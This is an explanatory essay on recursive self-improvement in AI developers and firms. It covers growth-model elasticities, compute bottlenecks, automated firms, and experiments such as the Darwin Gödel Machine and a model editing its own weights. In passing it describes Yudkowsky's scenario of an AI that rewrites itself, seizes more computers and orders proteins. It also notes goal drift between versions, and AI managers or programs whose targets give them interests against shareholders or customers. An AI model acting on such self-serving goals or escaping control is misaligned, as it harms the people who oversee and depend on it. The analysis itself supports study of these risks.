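Running workers faster helps most when the whole cycle of improvement can happen in software. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* explains why using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, just enough for the reaction to grow. About 0.6 per cent of the new neutrons came out late, as fragments of split atoms broke down further. Each neutron led to only 0.9946 neutrons that were released immediately, so the reaction could grow only as the late ones arrived, and it doubled every two minutes. If 1.0006 had been released immediately, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

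A digital firm can change its software quickly, but new chip factories take much longer to build. If each software change leads to more than one further software change, the firm can improve as fast as it can change its software. If the feedback factor exceeds one only when it includes the new chips that the firm's profits pay for, faster digital workers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. Yudkowsky's explosion scenario assumes the first case, because its AI rewrites its own software or gains access to more existing computers and doesn't have to wait for new factories. The records of human organizations contain almost no evidence about which case would apply.

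A digital firm could also test a reorganization on a copy of itself, which a company of people can't do. It could give the original and the reorganized copy the same 1,000 orders and delete whichever did worse. With enough computing power, it could test every combination of ten practices, and so find changes that work well together but look bad when tried alone.

But testing the copied sales department requires customers, whom the firm can't copy. It can simulate them, but then the test depends on how well the firm already understands its customers. Or it can try the new version on some real customers and wait for their reactions. Undoing a change is limited in a similar way. A bank can restore yesterday's software in minutes, but that won't bring back a payment it sent to the wrong account.

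Copies could also share experience. Suppose a task follows the 20 per cent learning curve from aircraft factories, and 1,000 copies each do it once and pool what they learn. That is ten doublings of experience, enough to cut the labour per task to about 11 per cent of its initial level. One worker would have to do the task 1,000 times to improve as much. But the next ten doublings take a million tasks in total, so each of the 1,000 copies has to do about 1,000. Pooling brings the early gains sooner without changing the shape of the curve. This calculation also overstates the gain, because copies that work at the same time can't learn from each other until they have finished, and may all make the same beginner's mistake.

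Today's language models don't combine their experience automatically. Someone has to collect records of the work, decide which lessons are right, and then either retrain the model or write the lessons into a document that every copy reads. Lambert doubts that today's kind of progress will bring continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use.

### Firms without people

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel took these features to their extreme in *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He assumes that AI can already do almost anything a person can, and gives only a 25 per cent chance that firms of such AIs would work roughly as he describes. In his account, a firm copies its best workers, including their tacit knowledge, and whole teams that have worked well together. Copies of one chief executive replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, and a central version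 of that executive learns from everything the copies see.

Patel thinks the deepest change is that automated firms could reproduce. A firm could staff a new branch with exact copies of an existing branch's workers, so the new branch would inherit the firm's whole advantage instead of a small part of it. Selection among firms could then raise an industry's productivity much faster. However, selection only works if there are differences, so the firm would have to vary some branches on purpose and accept that most of the changes would make them worse.

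Patel also expects employees' conflicts of interest to disappear inside such firms. This is plausible for some of the conflicts described earlier. A digital cutter in Sialkot would lose no wages by using the new die, and a program that runs a warehouse would have no career to protect, though its training or targets could still give it a reason to keep the warehouse open. But a firm can easily create new conflicts through the targets it sets. If it scores one program on sales and another on how few customers complain, the first can raise its score by making promises that lead to complaints and lower the second's score.

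One participant in the forum discussion compared copies to identical twins, who start alike but grow apart, and thought that thousands of copies would be only slightly easier to coordinate than strangers. That seems too pessimistic, because the firm can reset software. If it restarted every copy from the same saved state each morning, the copies would never drift far apart, but they would forget what they had learned the day before unless the firm had pooled it.

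Digital workers would not change the owners' incentives, so a secure monopolist would still gain less from a better method than a competitive firm would. Patel also expects a worse conflict between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. In his account, the market still serves as an outside test, because a very large firm might otherwise pursue internal measures of success that have little to do with what customers will pay for. Profits arrive slowly, so a firm that reorganized itself daily would still wait months to learn whether the changes made money.

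### How a model changes itself in practice

A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. People can't read them like a program and correct the faulty line, and an AI system usually changes itself in one of four less direct ways.

The quickest way to improve an AI system is to change the software around the model, such as its standing instructions, its tools and the checks on its answers. These are ordinary code and text, so a model can rewrite them and restore the old version if the new one is worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, rewrites its own code. Another way is to train the model on new data. In a system called SEAL, a model writes its own training examples and is then trained on them.

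The third route is to change the training procedure. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI, with researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, had a language model propose ways of training other models to give the answers people prefer, including an algorithm called DiscoPOP that the model discovered and wrote itself. The fourth route is to help build a successor, which is what the programmer Simon Willison means by recursive self-improvement. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says he thinks it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no people involved.

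How an organization can improve its model depends on who owns it. A bank that rents a model can change the software around it and perhaps supply training data, but the developer controls how the model is trained and what replaces it. When the developer releases a better model, the bank improves because of an outside input, as it would if it bought a faster machine. The bank can improve faster for as long as better models keep coming, but it isn't sustaining that acceleration itself.

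There is now also evidence of a direct route, in which a model edits its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an openly available model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace for running code. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out each change itself. It read its own internal signals, looked for the source of a failure and changed the weights there. One failure was that it sometimes repeated a sentence until it reached its length limit, in one answer 549 times.

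The best edit raised the model's accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, while the smaller models in the same family made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, and that nobody seems to have replicated the result. The experiment shows that a model can repair some of its own faults directly, but it did not test whether one repair makes the next easier, which a feedback factor depends on.

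### One firm's tools against everyone's

Even a firm that improves itself quickly may not pull away from the rest of the economy, which is improving too. In posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that plans to let its tools improve one another as fast as they can, and to keep the main improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He argues that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

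Hanson's real-world test case was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. It had a long head start with what Hanson calls the most powerful invention of the century, and was using it to improve itself. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools hadn't made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson attributes this to a good tool needing thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually coming from a large community of builders and users.

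Suppose the world's toolmakers come up with 1,000 useful improvements a year, and one firm employs 1 per cent of those toolmakers. Working alone, the firm produces about 10 improvements, so its staff would have to become 100 times as productive to match the world's total. If it instead buys everyone else's improvements and keeps its own secret, it has 1,000 while its rivals have 990, a lead of only about 1 per cent.

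Copying digital workers could change the firm's share. If the firm could run 100 digital toolmakers for each person it used to employ, it alone would match the rest of the world. But rivals can buy computing power too, so the lead would last only while the firm had a better digital worker that they couldn't buy or imitate, or more computing power than they could get.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that we should look at how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next step. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson didn't see why AI systems would have more of this cumulative advantage than a team of people with tools. But a better training method can produce a better inventor of training methods, whereas a better text editor didn't make Engelbart's engineers any cleverer. A single team that ran out of money is also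 weak evidence about what self-improving tools can do.

Impressive new AI systems prompted Hanson to return to the question in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Update*. He noted that these systems had done almost no self-improvement, and that the best was only slightly ahead of the second and third best. The first observation is out of date, since models now help to change their own code and training. The second is still a good test of his view. If self-improvement lets one firm outrun an economy that trades tools, its lead over its closest rivals should keep growing.

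Lambert accepts that AI models have become central to developing new ones, but expects progress to look more like a straight line than an explosion. He argues that an explosion requires a closed loop, in which each model yields a bigger improvement than the last and no efficiency is lost. One loss he describes is in supervision. A researcher gains a lot by directing three or four AI agents and can sometimes use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI managers might take over that job, though he expects them to run into the same problem. Another loss comes from office politics. The early experiments cost less than $1 million a day, and he doubts that companies will let AI systems spend billions on research without people arguing over who gets the money.

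### Checking changes and keeping the goal

An organization that can change itself every hour needs to know just as often whether the change was good. For work with clear right answers, it can compare the old and new versions on the same problems, as Fan and colleagues did. But small gains are hard to distinguish from luck. If a program answers about half of its test questions correctly, 200 answers from each version are enough to show a gain of 10 percentage points fairly clearly, while a gain of 1 point takes about 20,000 answers from each. Giving both versions the same questions reduces these numbers, but a gain a tenth as large still takes about 100 times as much testing. A firm that has made its large improvements will therefore use a growing share of its computing power to check small ones.

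The harder cases have no single score to improve. Lambert points out that AI agents already do well at improving one measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything worse. In his experience, over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model has to stay good at everything else.

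A change can also improve a system's skill while altering its goals. Hanson calls this value drift, and thought recent systems showed little sign of it because their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system. *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs* argues, however, that current models get most of their behaviour from data, whereas most improvements to training algorithms so far have been value-neutral. If so, a model that writes its own training examples is more likely to change its goals by accident than one that finds a faster training algorithm.

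Drift can build up even if no single step is bad. Suppose each version of a loan-approval program decides 99 per cent of cases as the previous version would have. If nothing corrects the differences, after 100 versions as few as 37 per cent of its decisions may match the original's. The bank could compare every version with the original instead of the previous one, but improvements in the program and changes in its goal would both show up as disagreement with the original, so the bank would have to tell them apart.

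In ordinary organizations, employees' resistance to change slows this kind of drift, just as it slows good reforms. If a manager tells 1,000 loan officers to ignore a customer's ability to repay, some will question the order or refuse, while 1,000 copies of an AI might all comply within a minute. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model built by another model, according to The Rio Times. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it would limit how fast the organization could improve. If one team of reviewers needs a working day for each version, the firm can adopt only about 250 versions a year, however quickly it produces them.

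### Waiting for the physical world, customers and the law

Some improvements require an experiment outside the computer. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI designs new proteins and orders them from laboratories, some of which deliver in 72 hours. If every round had to wait for such a delivery, the process could complete about 120 rounds a year, even if the AI thought instantly. Ordering many designs at once would help if the experiments were independent, but the AI can't base its next experiment on results that haven't arrived. Better simulations could replace some experiments, once enough real ones have shown that the simulations are accurate.

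Customers also take time to adapt. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread only as fast as people, organizations and institutions can adapt, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The forty-year wait for electric factories fits their view. Their view applies less well to a firm that is digital from the start, because that firm has no old staff or buildings to adapt. But the firm still sells to organizations that do. A hospital that takes a year to approve new software won't benefit from 12 monthly improvements until the year is over.

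The argument is weakest for an organization that is its own customer. A company that builds AI tools for its own programmers can use each version the same day, so slow customers affect its income more than its rate of improvement. It will eventually need that income to pay for computing power, unless investors are willing to wait.

Laws can keep people in an organization after they are no longer technically needed, for instance by requiring a human director or a licensed professional's signature. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the next 15 years, the first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks with human boards. Many later firms in the story automate all their management but keep people for physical tasks until cheap robots arrive in the late 2030s. The dates are guesses, but firms would plausibly automate management before warehouse work,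 since most of a manager's work is already done through a computer.

How much a law requiring a person's involvement slows a firm depends on what the person has to do. A director who signs the accounts once a year causes very little delay. If a regulator has to review every new version of a bank's payment software and each review takes four weeks, the bank can release about 13 versions a year. Faster digital programmers would put more changes into each version, which could make the reviews take longer.

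## Growth models: when improvement feeds on itself

An organization can still improve itself when a review is slow or a laboratory delivery is late, but each improvement contributes less to the next. Economists measure the strength of such an effect by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If a bakery hires 10 per cent more bakers, keeps the same ovens and bakes about 6 per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is about 0.6.

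Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose 1 per cent more bakers produce 0.6 per cent more bread, and 1 per cent more bread raises the bakery's revenue by only 0.5 per cent, because the bakery has to cut its prices to sell the extra loaves. Then 1 per cent more bakers raise revenue by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 per cent. If one elasticity in the chain is close to zero, the combined elasticity is also close to zero, even if the others are large.

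If a chain leads back to where it started, it forms a feedback loop, and the product of its elasticities measures the loop's strength. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to work out when a company that develops AI could keep speeding up on its own.

### From better algorithms to faster research

Their growth model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an equally capable AI model. If they need only a third as much, efficiency has tripled. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

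The core loop has three steps:

1. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power.
2. The more capable model does more of the research, or does it better.
3. The extra research produces the next better algorithms sooner.

The algorithms that researchers already have also affect the next discovery directly. They can make it harder, because the easy ideas are gone, or easier, because researchers have more to build on. The total elasticity adds this direct effect to the core loop:

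*E* = *d* + *s* × *c*

Here *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The speed of discovery is the amount of algorithmic efficiency that researchers add in a year, and *s* is the percentage by which that speed rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. *d* is the direct effect.

Progress speeds up by itself if *E* is greater than one. Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and rises by 10 a year, or 10 per cent. Once it reaches 200, it has to rise by 20 a year to keep growing at 10 per cent. An elasticity of one means that the yearly gain doubles like this whenever the level doubles. If *E* is greater than one, the gain more than doubles, so the growth rate rises.

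| Total elasticity | Growth rate at a level of 100 | At 200 | At 400 | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 7.1% | 5.0% | Growth slows |
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | Growth stays constant |
| 1.2 | 10% | 11.5% | 13.2% | Self-sustaining acceleration |

In the first row, the company keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year unless it adds staff or computing power. Any small change in the elasticity moves growth from the middle row into one of the other two regimes.

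Full automation would not guarantee the explosion that I. J. Good predicted. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a fully automated laboratory can still have a total elasticity below one if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. A laboratory that still employs people can also have a total elasticity above one.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Nobody has measured all these elasticities directly. To make use of past data, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI systems and experimental compute (computing power spent on testing research ideas) into one quantity, research effort. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes

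return to research × research gain per point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it already accounts for the direct effect *d*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models evaluated on different tests on a common scale. The research gain per point is how much more research a company gets done with a model one point better. The 6.5 comes from how models' scores rise with the computing power used to train them. Doubling that power adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 × ln 2. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

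With a return of 1, the research gain per point has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would meet this condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than that.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, that would be about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09^16 is about 4.

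If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the company needs twice as much research effort to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Its models are now 4.5 points better, and each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, so the total rises only about 1.5 times. Progress slows unless the company finds the remaining research effort elsewhere.

Doubling the assumed return to research, from 1 to 2, reverses this conclusion. The company then needs only about 1.4 times as much effort after efficiency doubles, and its better models supply more than that. The threshold falls to 7.7 per cent a point, below the estimated 9 per cent.

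| Return to research | Research gain needed per point | Left side of the condition, fourfold gain | Left side, twofold gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 15.4% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 12.8% | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 1.9 | 8.1% | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 7.7% | 1.13 | 0.56 |

A return near 2 is plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues list estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows between 1.5-fold and tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort tripled, the return would be about 2.1. However, research effort has probably grown faster than that since developers began running large numbers of coding agents, which would lower the return.

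The fourfold productivity gain is doubtful in the other direction, because Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research effort by less than four times, because experiments also take computing power. If the true gain is twofold, the condition fails in every row of the table.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose AI had made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all sixteen. The gain would be about 5 per cent per point over the first eight and about 13 per cent, close to the threshold, over the last eight. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing.

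The 6.5 is the best measured of the three numbers, but it is based on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Some evidence suggests that they help more in the largest models. If so, part of the past progress depended on growing computing power, and a company with a fixed amount of it would get less from each discovery.

Two of the nine economists discuss the calibration in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They call it "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. For the loop to be self-sustaining already, the estimate of a fourfold gain would have to be far too low, or the return to research much higher than 1. But a moderate rise in the gain per point would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining.

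### More tasks, or cheaper work

If a growth model uses a single number for capability and treats research effort as a total, enough beginners can replace a brilliant scientist, which is hard to believe. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress: the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

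Expanding the range of tasks AI can do is no substitute for reducing the computing power it needs, or vice versa. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power to run AI that does the work of 1,000 more. If the AI learns to do every task but still needs as much computing power to run, the laboratory ends up with the equivalent of 2,000 researchers and stays there.

If the AI instead becomes almost free to run but can do only half the tasks, the people move to the other half. With Tadepalli's value for how well extra work on one task makes up for less on another, the laboratory's research can reach at most about six times what its people could do alone. If extra work on one task could not make up for less on another at all, the limit would be two, as in Amdahl's law. When the AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit rises from six to about 370.

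Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns have to be greater than one for an explosion. For the share of tasks, he estimates how fast the portion that only people can do is shrinking by combining METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled every four to seven months.

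| | Central estimate of the return | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of tasks that AI can do | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Work per unit of computing power | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

He drew all the uncertain inputs at random many times, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the draws. Most of the uncertainty that could be resolved by knowing a single input came from how fast AI work gets cheaper. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws where it got cheaper most slowly, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth where it got cheaper fastest.

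These results are compatible with the lower figure from Cunningham and colleagues because they answer different questions. Cunningham's 9 per cent describes how strong the loop has been recently. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually keep accelerating if the same trends continued and AI took over more and more tasks. A laboratory could therefore be below the threshold today and still be on the way to an explosion. Tadepalli's 49 per cent is too high as a forecast, though, because his model leaves out limits on the computing power available for experiments and training.

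### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A laboratory with many more researchers could choose its experiments more carefully, but it would still need compute to run them. That need could stop an acceleration, depending on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above one, a growing workforce of AI researchers can keep raising research effort with fixed experimental compute, but if it is below one, the fixed compute eventually caps research effort.

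Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If a company responds by using far more computing power per employee, the two can probably replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate was 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee when labour becomes twice as expensive relative to computing. They then accounted for the growth of the newest models, which meant that an experiment at nearly full size needed far more computing power than before. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves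 nothing without additional large experiments.

Both estimates use the same 27 yearly observations, but they measure growth in research computing power differently. If a laboratory's computing power grows tenfold and its newest model also needs ten times as much, the laboratory can test ten times as many ideas on small models as before, but no more at full size. The first estimate is closer to the truth if small tests show what will work in large models, and the second if they don't.

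The data can't settle this question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If the assumed share were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would matter little. But a share that changed over time could distort both estimates, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

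A laboratory can get more from its computing power by learning from smaller tests. If tests a thousandth of the full size are informative enough, it can run a thousand times as many. But this raises the cap on the number of tests only once, so to keep accelerating with the same computers, the laboratory would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and that further research might improve this. They call the evidence on computing power mixed.

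Experiments also take time. A training run can last three months or more, which allows at most four rounds a year if each must finish before the next starts. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though it is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of its own development much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show what follows with a model in which training depends on two processes and the computing costs of both add up. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes and *A* is the efficiency of the whole, then

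1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Each fraction is the computing power one process uses. When both efficiencies start at 1, each process uses one unit, the total is 2, and overall efficiency is 0.5. Suppose AI improves only the second process, by 10 per cent in the first period, then by 20, 40, 80 per cent and so on.

| Period | Growth of *A*₂ | *A*₂ | Overall efficiency *A* | Growth of *A* |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
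| 0 | – | 1.0 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 0.52 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.3 | 0.57 | 9% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.8 | 0.65 | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 3.3 | 0.77 | 18% |
| 5 | 160% | 8.6 | 0.90 | 17% |
| 6 | 320% | 36.3 | 0.97 | 9% |
| 7 | 640% | 268.8 | 0.996 | 2% |

The first process still uses one unit of resources, so overall efficiency can never exceed 1, twice its starting value. Yet the whole system accelerates for four periods, and someone who measured only its overall growth would have good reason to expect more. By period 7 the second process uses almost no resources, so improving it further barely raises overall efficiency, even though AI is improving it faster than ever.

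The table also assumes that the second process can improve without limit. In practice, some parts have little room to improve. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code would run them only twice as fast.

A spurt can restart if AI begins to help with the neglected part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most useful at first where checking results takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less useful in designing new kinds of model, where a proper test takes many. So it would be useful to know which parts of the work AI is speeding up, as well as how fast the whole is moving.

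### Narrow and broad capability

Even a lasting acceleration might not make AI much more useful for other work, because the core loop only requires AI to get better at finding algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow capability and contrast it with broad capability, which raises economic output. A model could become very good at speeding up training code while learning little about running a hospital.

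Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, again in six, and again in three. Each doubling adds four points of narrow capability, but the gains in broad capability are four points, then two, then one.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Narrow capability gained per year | Broad capability gained per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 12 months | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 6 months | 8 points | 4 points |
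| Third | 3 months | 16 points | 4 points |

The developer's research tools are improving four times as fast as at the start, but the customers see the same steady progress as before.

Differences in data could produce a gap like this. In coding and mathematics, a model can learn from its own attempts by automatically checking whether they worked. In biology or management, it often has to wait for slow and unclear feedback from the world. Narrow progress might still spread, for example if a system built to optimize algorithms found one that learns from far fewer examples. Organizational capability is mostly broad, so an acceleration inside AI laboratories would be weaker evidence about organizations in general than readers may assume from the headline numbers.

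### Loops that run through revenue

The calibration keeps computing power fixed, but a company with a better product earns more and can buy more chips and data, which raise capability again. The strengths of these revenue loops add to that of the core loop. If the core loop is at 0.56, as in the calibration, revenue loops with a combined strength above 0.44 would bring the total above 1, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

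These loops are slower, since data centres and chip factories take years to build. They are also hard to measure for a single company, because AI developers fund most of their spending with investors' money. A company can therefore expand before its products have earned anything, or run out of money while its technology is still improving.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help software developers, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

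In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automated all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. Output reached a singularity within six years, meaning it went to infinity in their equations. No real economy can do that, so the result is best read as growth becoming too fast for the model to describe. It is interesting mainly because so little automation outside software was enough. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, because fewer and fewer tasks remain to hold growth back. The growth spurt in the table ended because nothing improved the first process.

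### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number, like the one for the spread of a disease. It is close to the feedback factor from the forum discussion, but it also counts how much harder research becomes:

*R* = χ × *a* ÷ σ

Here *a* is how much a step forward in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the step makes further progress. If a step could raise research productivity by 30 per cent but only half of that gain survives, the actual gain is 15 per cent. If the same step makes further progress 12 per cent harder, *R* is 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25, and the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If it makes further progress 20 per cent harder, *R* is 0.75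 and the effects fade.

Burtsev concludes that a system can cross the threshold before anyone can see it accelerate. If *R* is 1.05 and a development cycle takes half a year, the effect of an extra improvement grows by at most 5 per cent per cycle. Doubling then takes at least 14 cycles, or seven years, and ordinary ups and downs in research could easily hide the growth. If *R* is 1.5, doubling could take less than a year.

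Fast progress is equally poor evidence that a company has crossed the threshold. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up everything, including how quickly easy ideas run out, so *R* doesn't change. To find out where a company stands relative to the threshold, someone would have to measure how much each generation of AI helps build the next.

Feedback can matter a great deal even below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios without feedback, AI reaches a first milestone after 24 years and a second after 96. With feedback that never reaches the threshold, it reaches the second after 74. In another scenario, *R* rises slightly above one and falls back well before the first milestone, but AI still reaches that milestone in 13 years. Nobody has estimated the inputs, so Burtsev chose them to illustrate different patterns, and the specific years mean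 little.

In the model, a group of organizations can be above the threshold even if no member would be on its own. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and every improvement in one also leads to 0.4 improvements in the other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, which puts the pair above the threshold. This fits Robin Hanson's view that toolmakers improve mostly through one another's work. It also means that measurements inside a single company could miss an acceleration across the industry.

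### What carries over to ordinary organizations

An AI developer is unusual because its product can do the work of its own staff. Chairs can't do a furniture maker's work, so the link from product to workforce is close to zero, which makes the whole feedback loop close to zero too. The company can still use its profits to buy better machines, but it has to sell more chairs first, and demand for chairs is limited.

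A company that writes its own tools has a feedback loop, but usually a weak one. Suppose 1 per cent better tools make its programmers only 0.3 per cent more productive, because they spend most of their day deciding what to build and talking to customers. If they put a fixed share of their time into the tools, the loop contributes an elasticity of about 0.3. Even if having good tools to build on directly adds another 0.4, the total is 0.7. Because this is below one, the tools keep getting better, but by a smaller percentage each year. For the total to reach one, the tools would have to help with about twice as much of the programmers' work.

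A company that rents AI gets any acceleration from outside, but its fees may help sustain a larger loop. Thousands of customers pay for the developer's chips, the chips help produce better models, and the customers then rent those models. Each customer's own loop can be far below the threshold while the group as a whole is above it. How much a customer gains then depends on how broadly capable the models are and on the customer's own bottlenecks.

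Growth spurts and the limit on experiments also apply to organizations. An insurer's AI may handle paperwork a hundred times faster, but people still have to inspect damaged houses. A restaurant chain can try new menus only on the customers it has.

### Recent forecasts

In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) about the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the same people might give higher numbers today.

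More recent forecasts are mostly about automation, which isn't the same as acceleration. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They think the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared.

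## Experiments with self-modifying software and companies run by AI agents

The results of the growth models depend heavily on how much each version of an AI system helps produce the next. Researchers can't rerun the AI industry to measure this, but they can let a small program rewrite its own code for a hundred rounds and score it after each round. They can also give AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps) a research problem to solve or a shop to run.

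### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats a loop:

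1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants.
2. A separate language model reads the records of a task that the agent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score has fallen. Otherwise the system discards it.

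The language model inside the agents never changed, so every gain came from the software around it, called the harness. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python programs, up from 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

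The starting agent was deliberately crude. It could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and one of the system's improvements was a tool for replacing specific text. Later versions also tried each task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. The final agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent designed by people, so much of its progress was catching up with existing agents.

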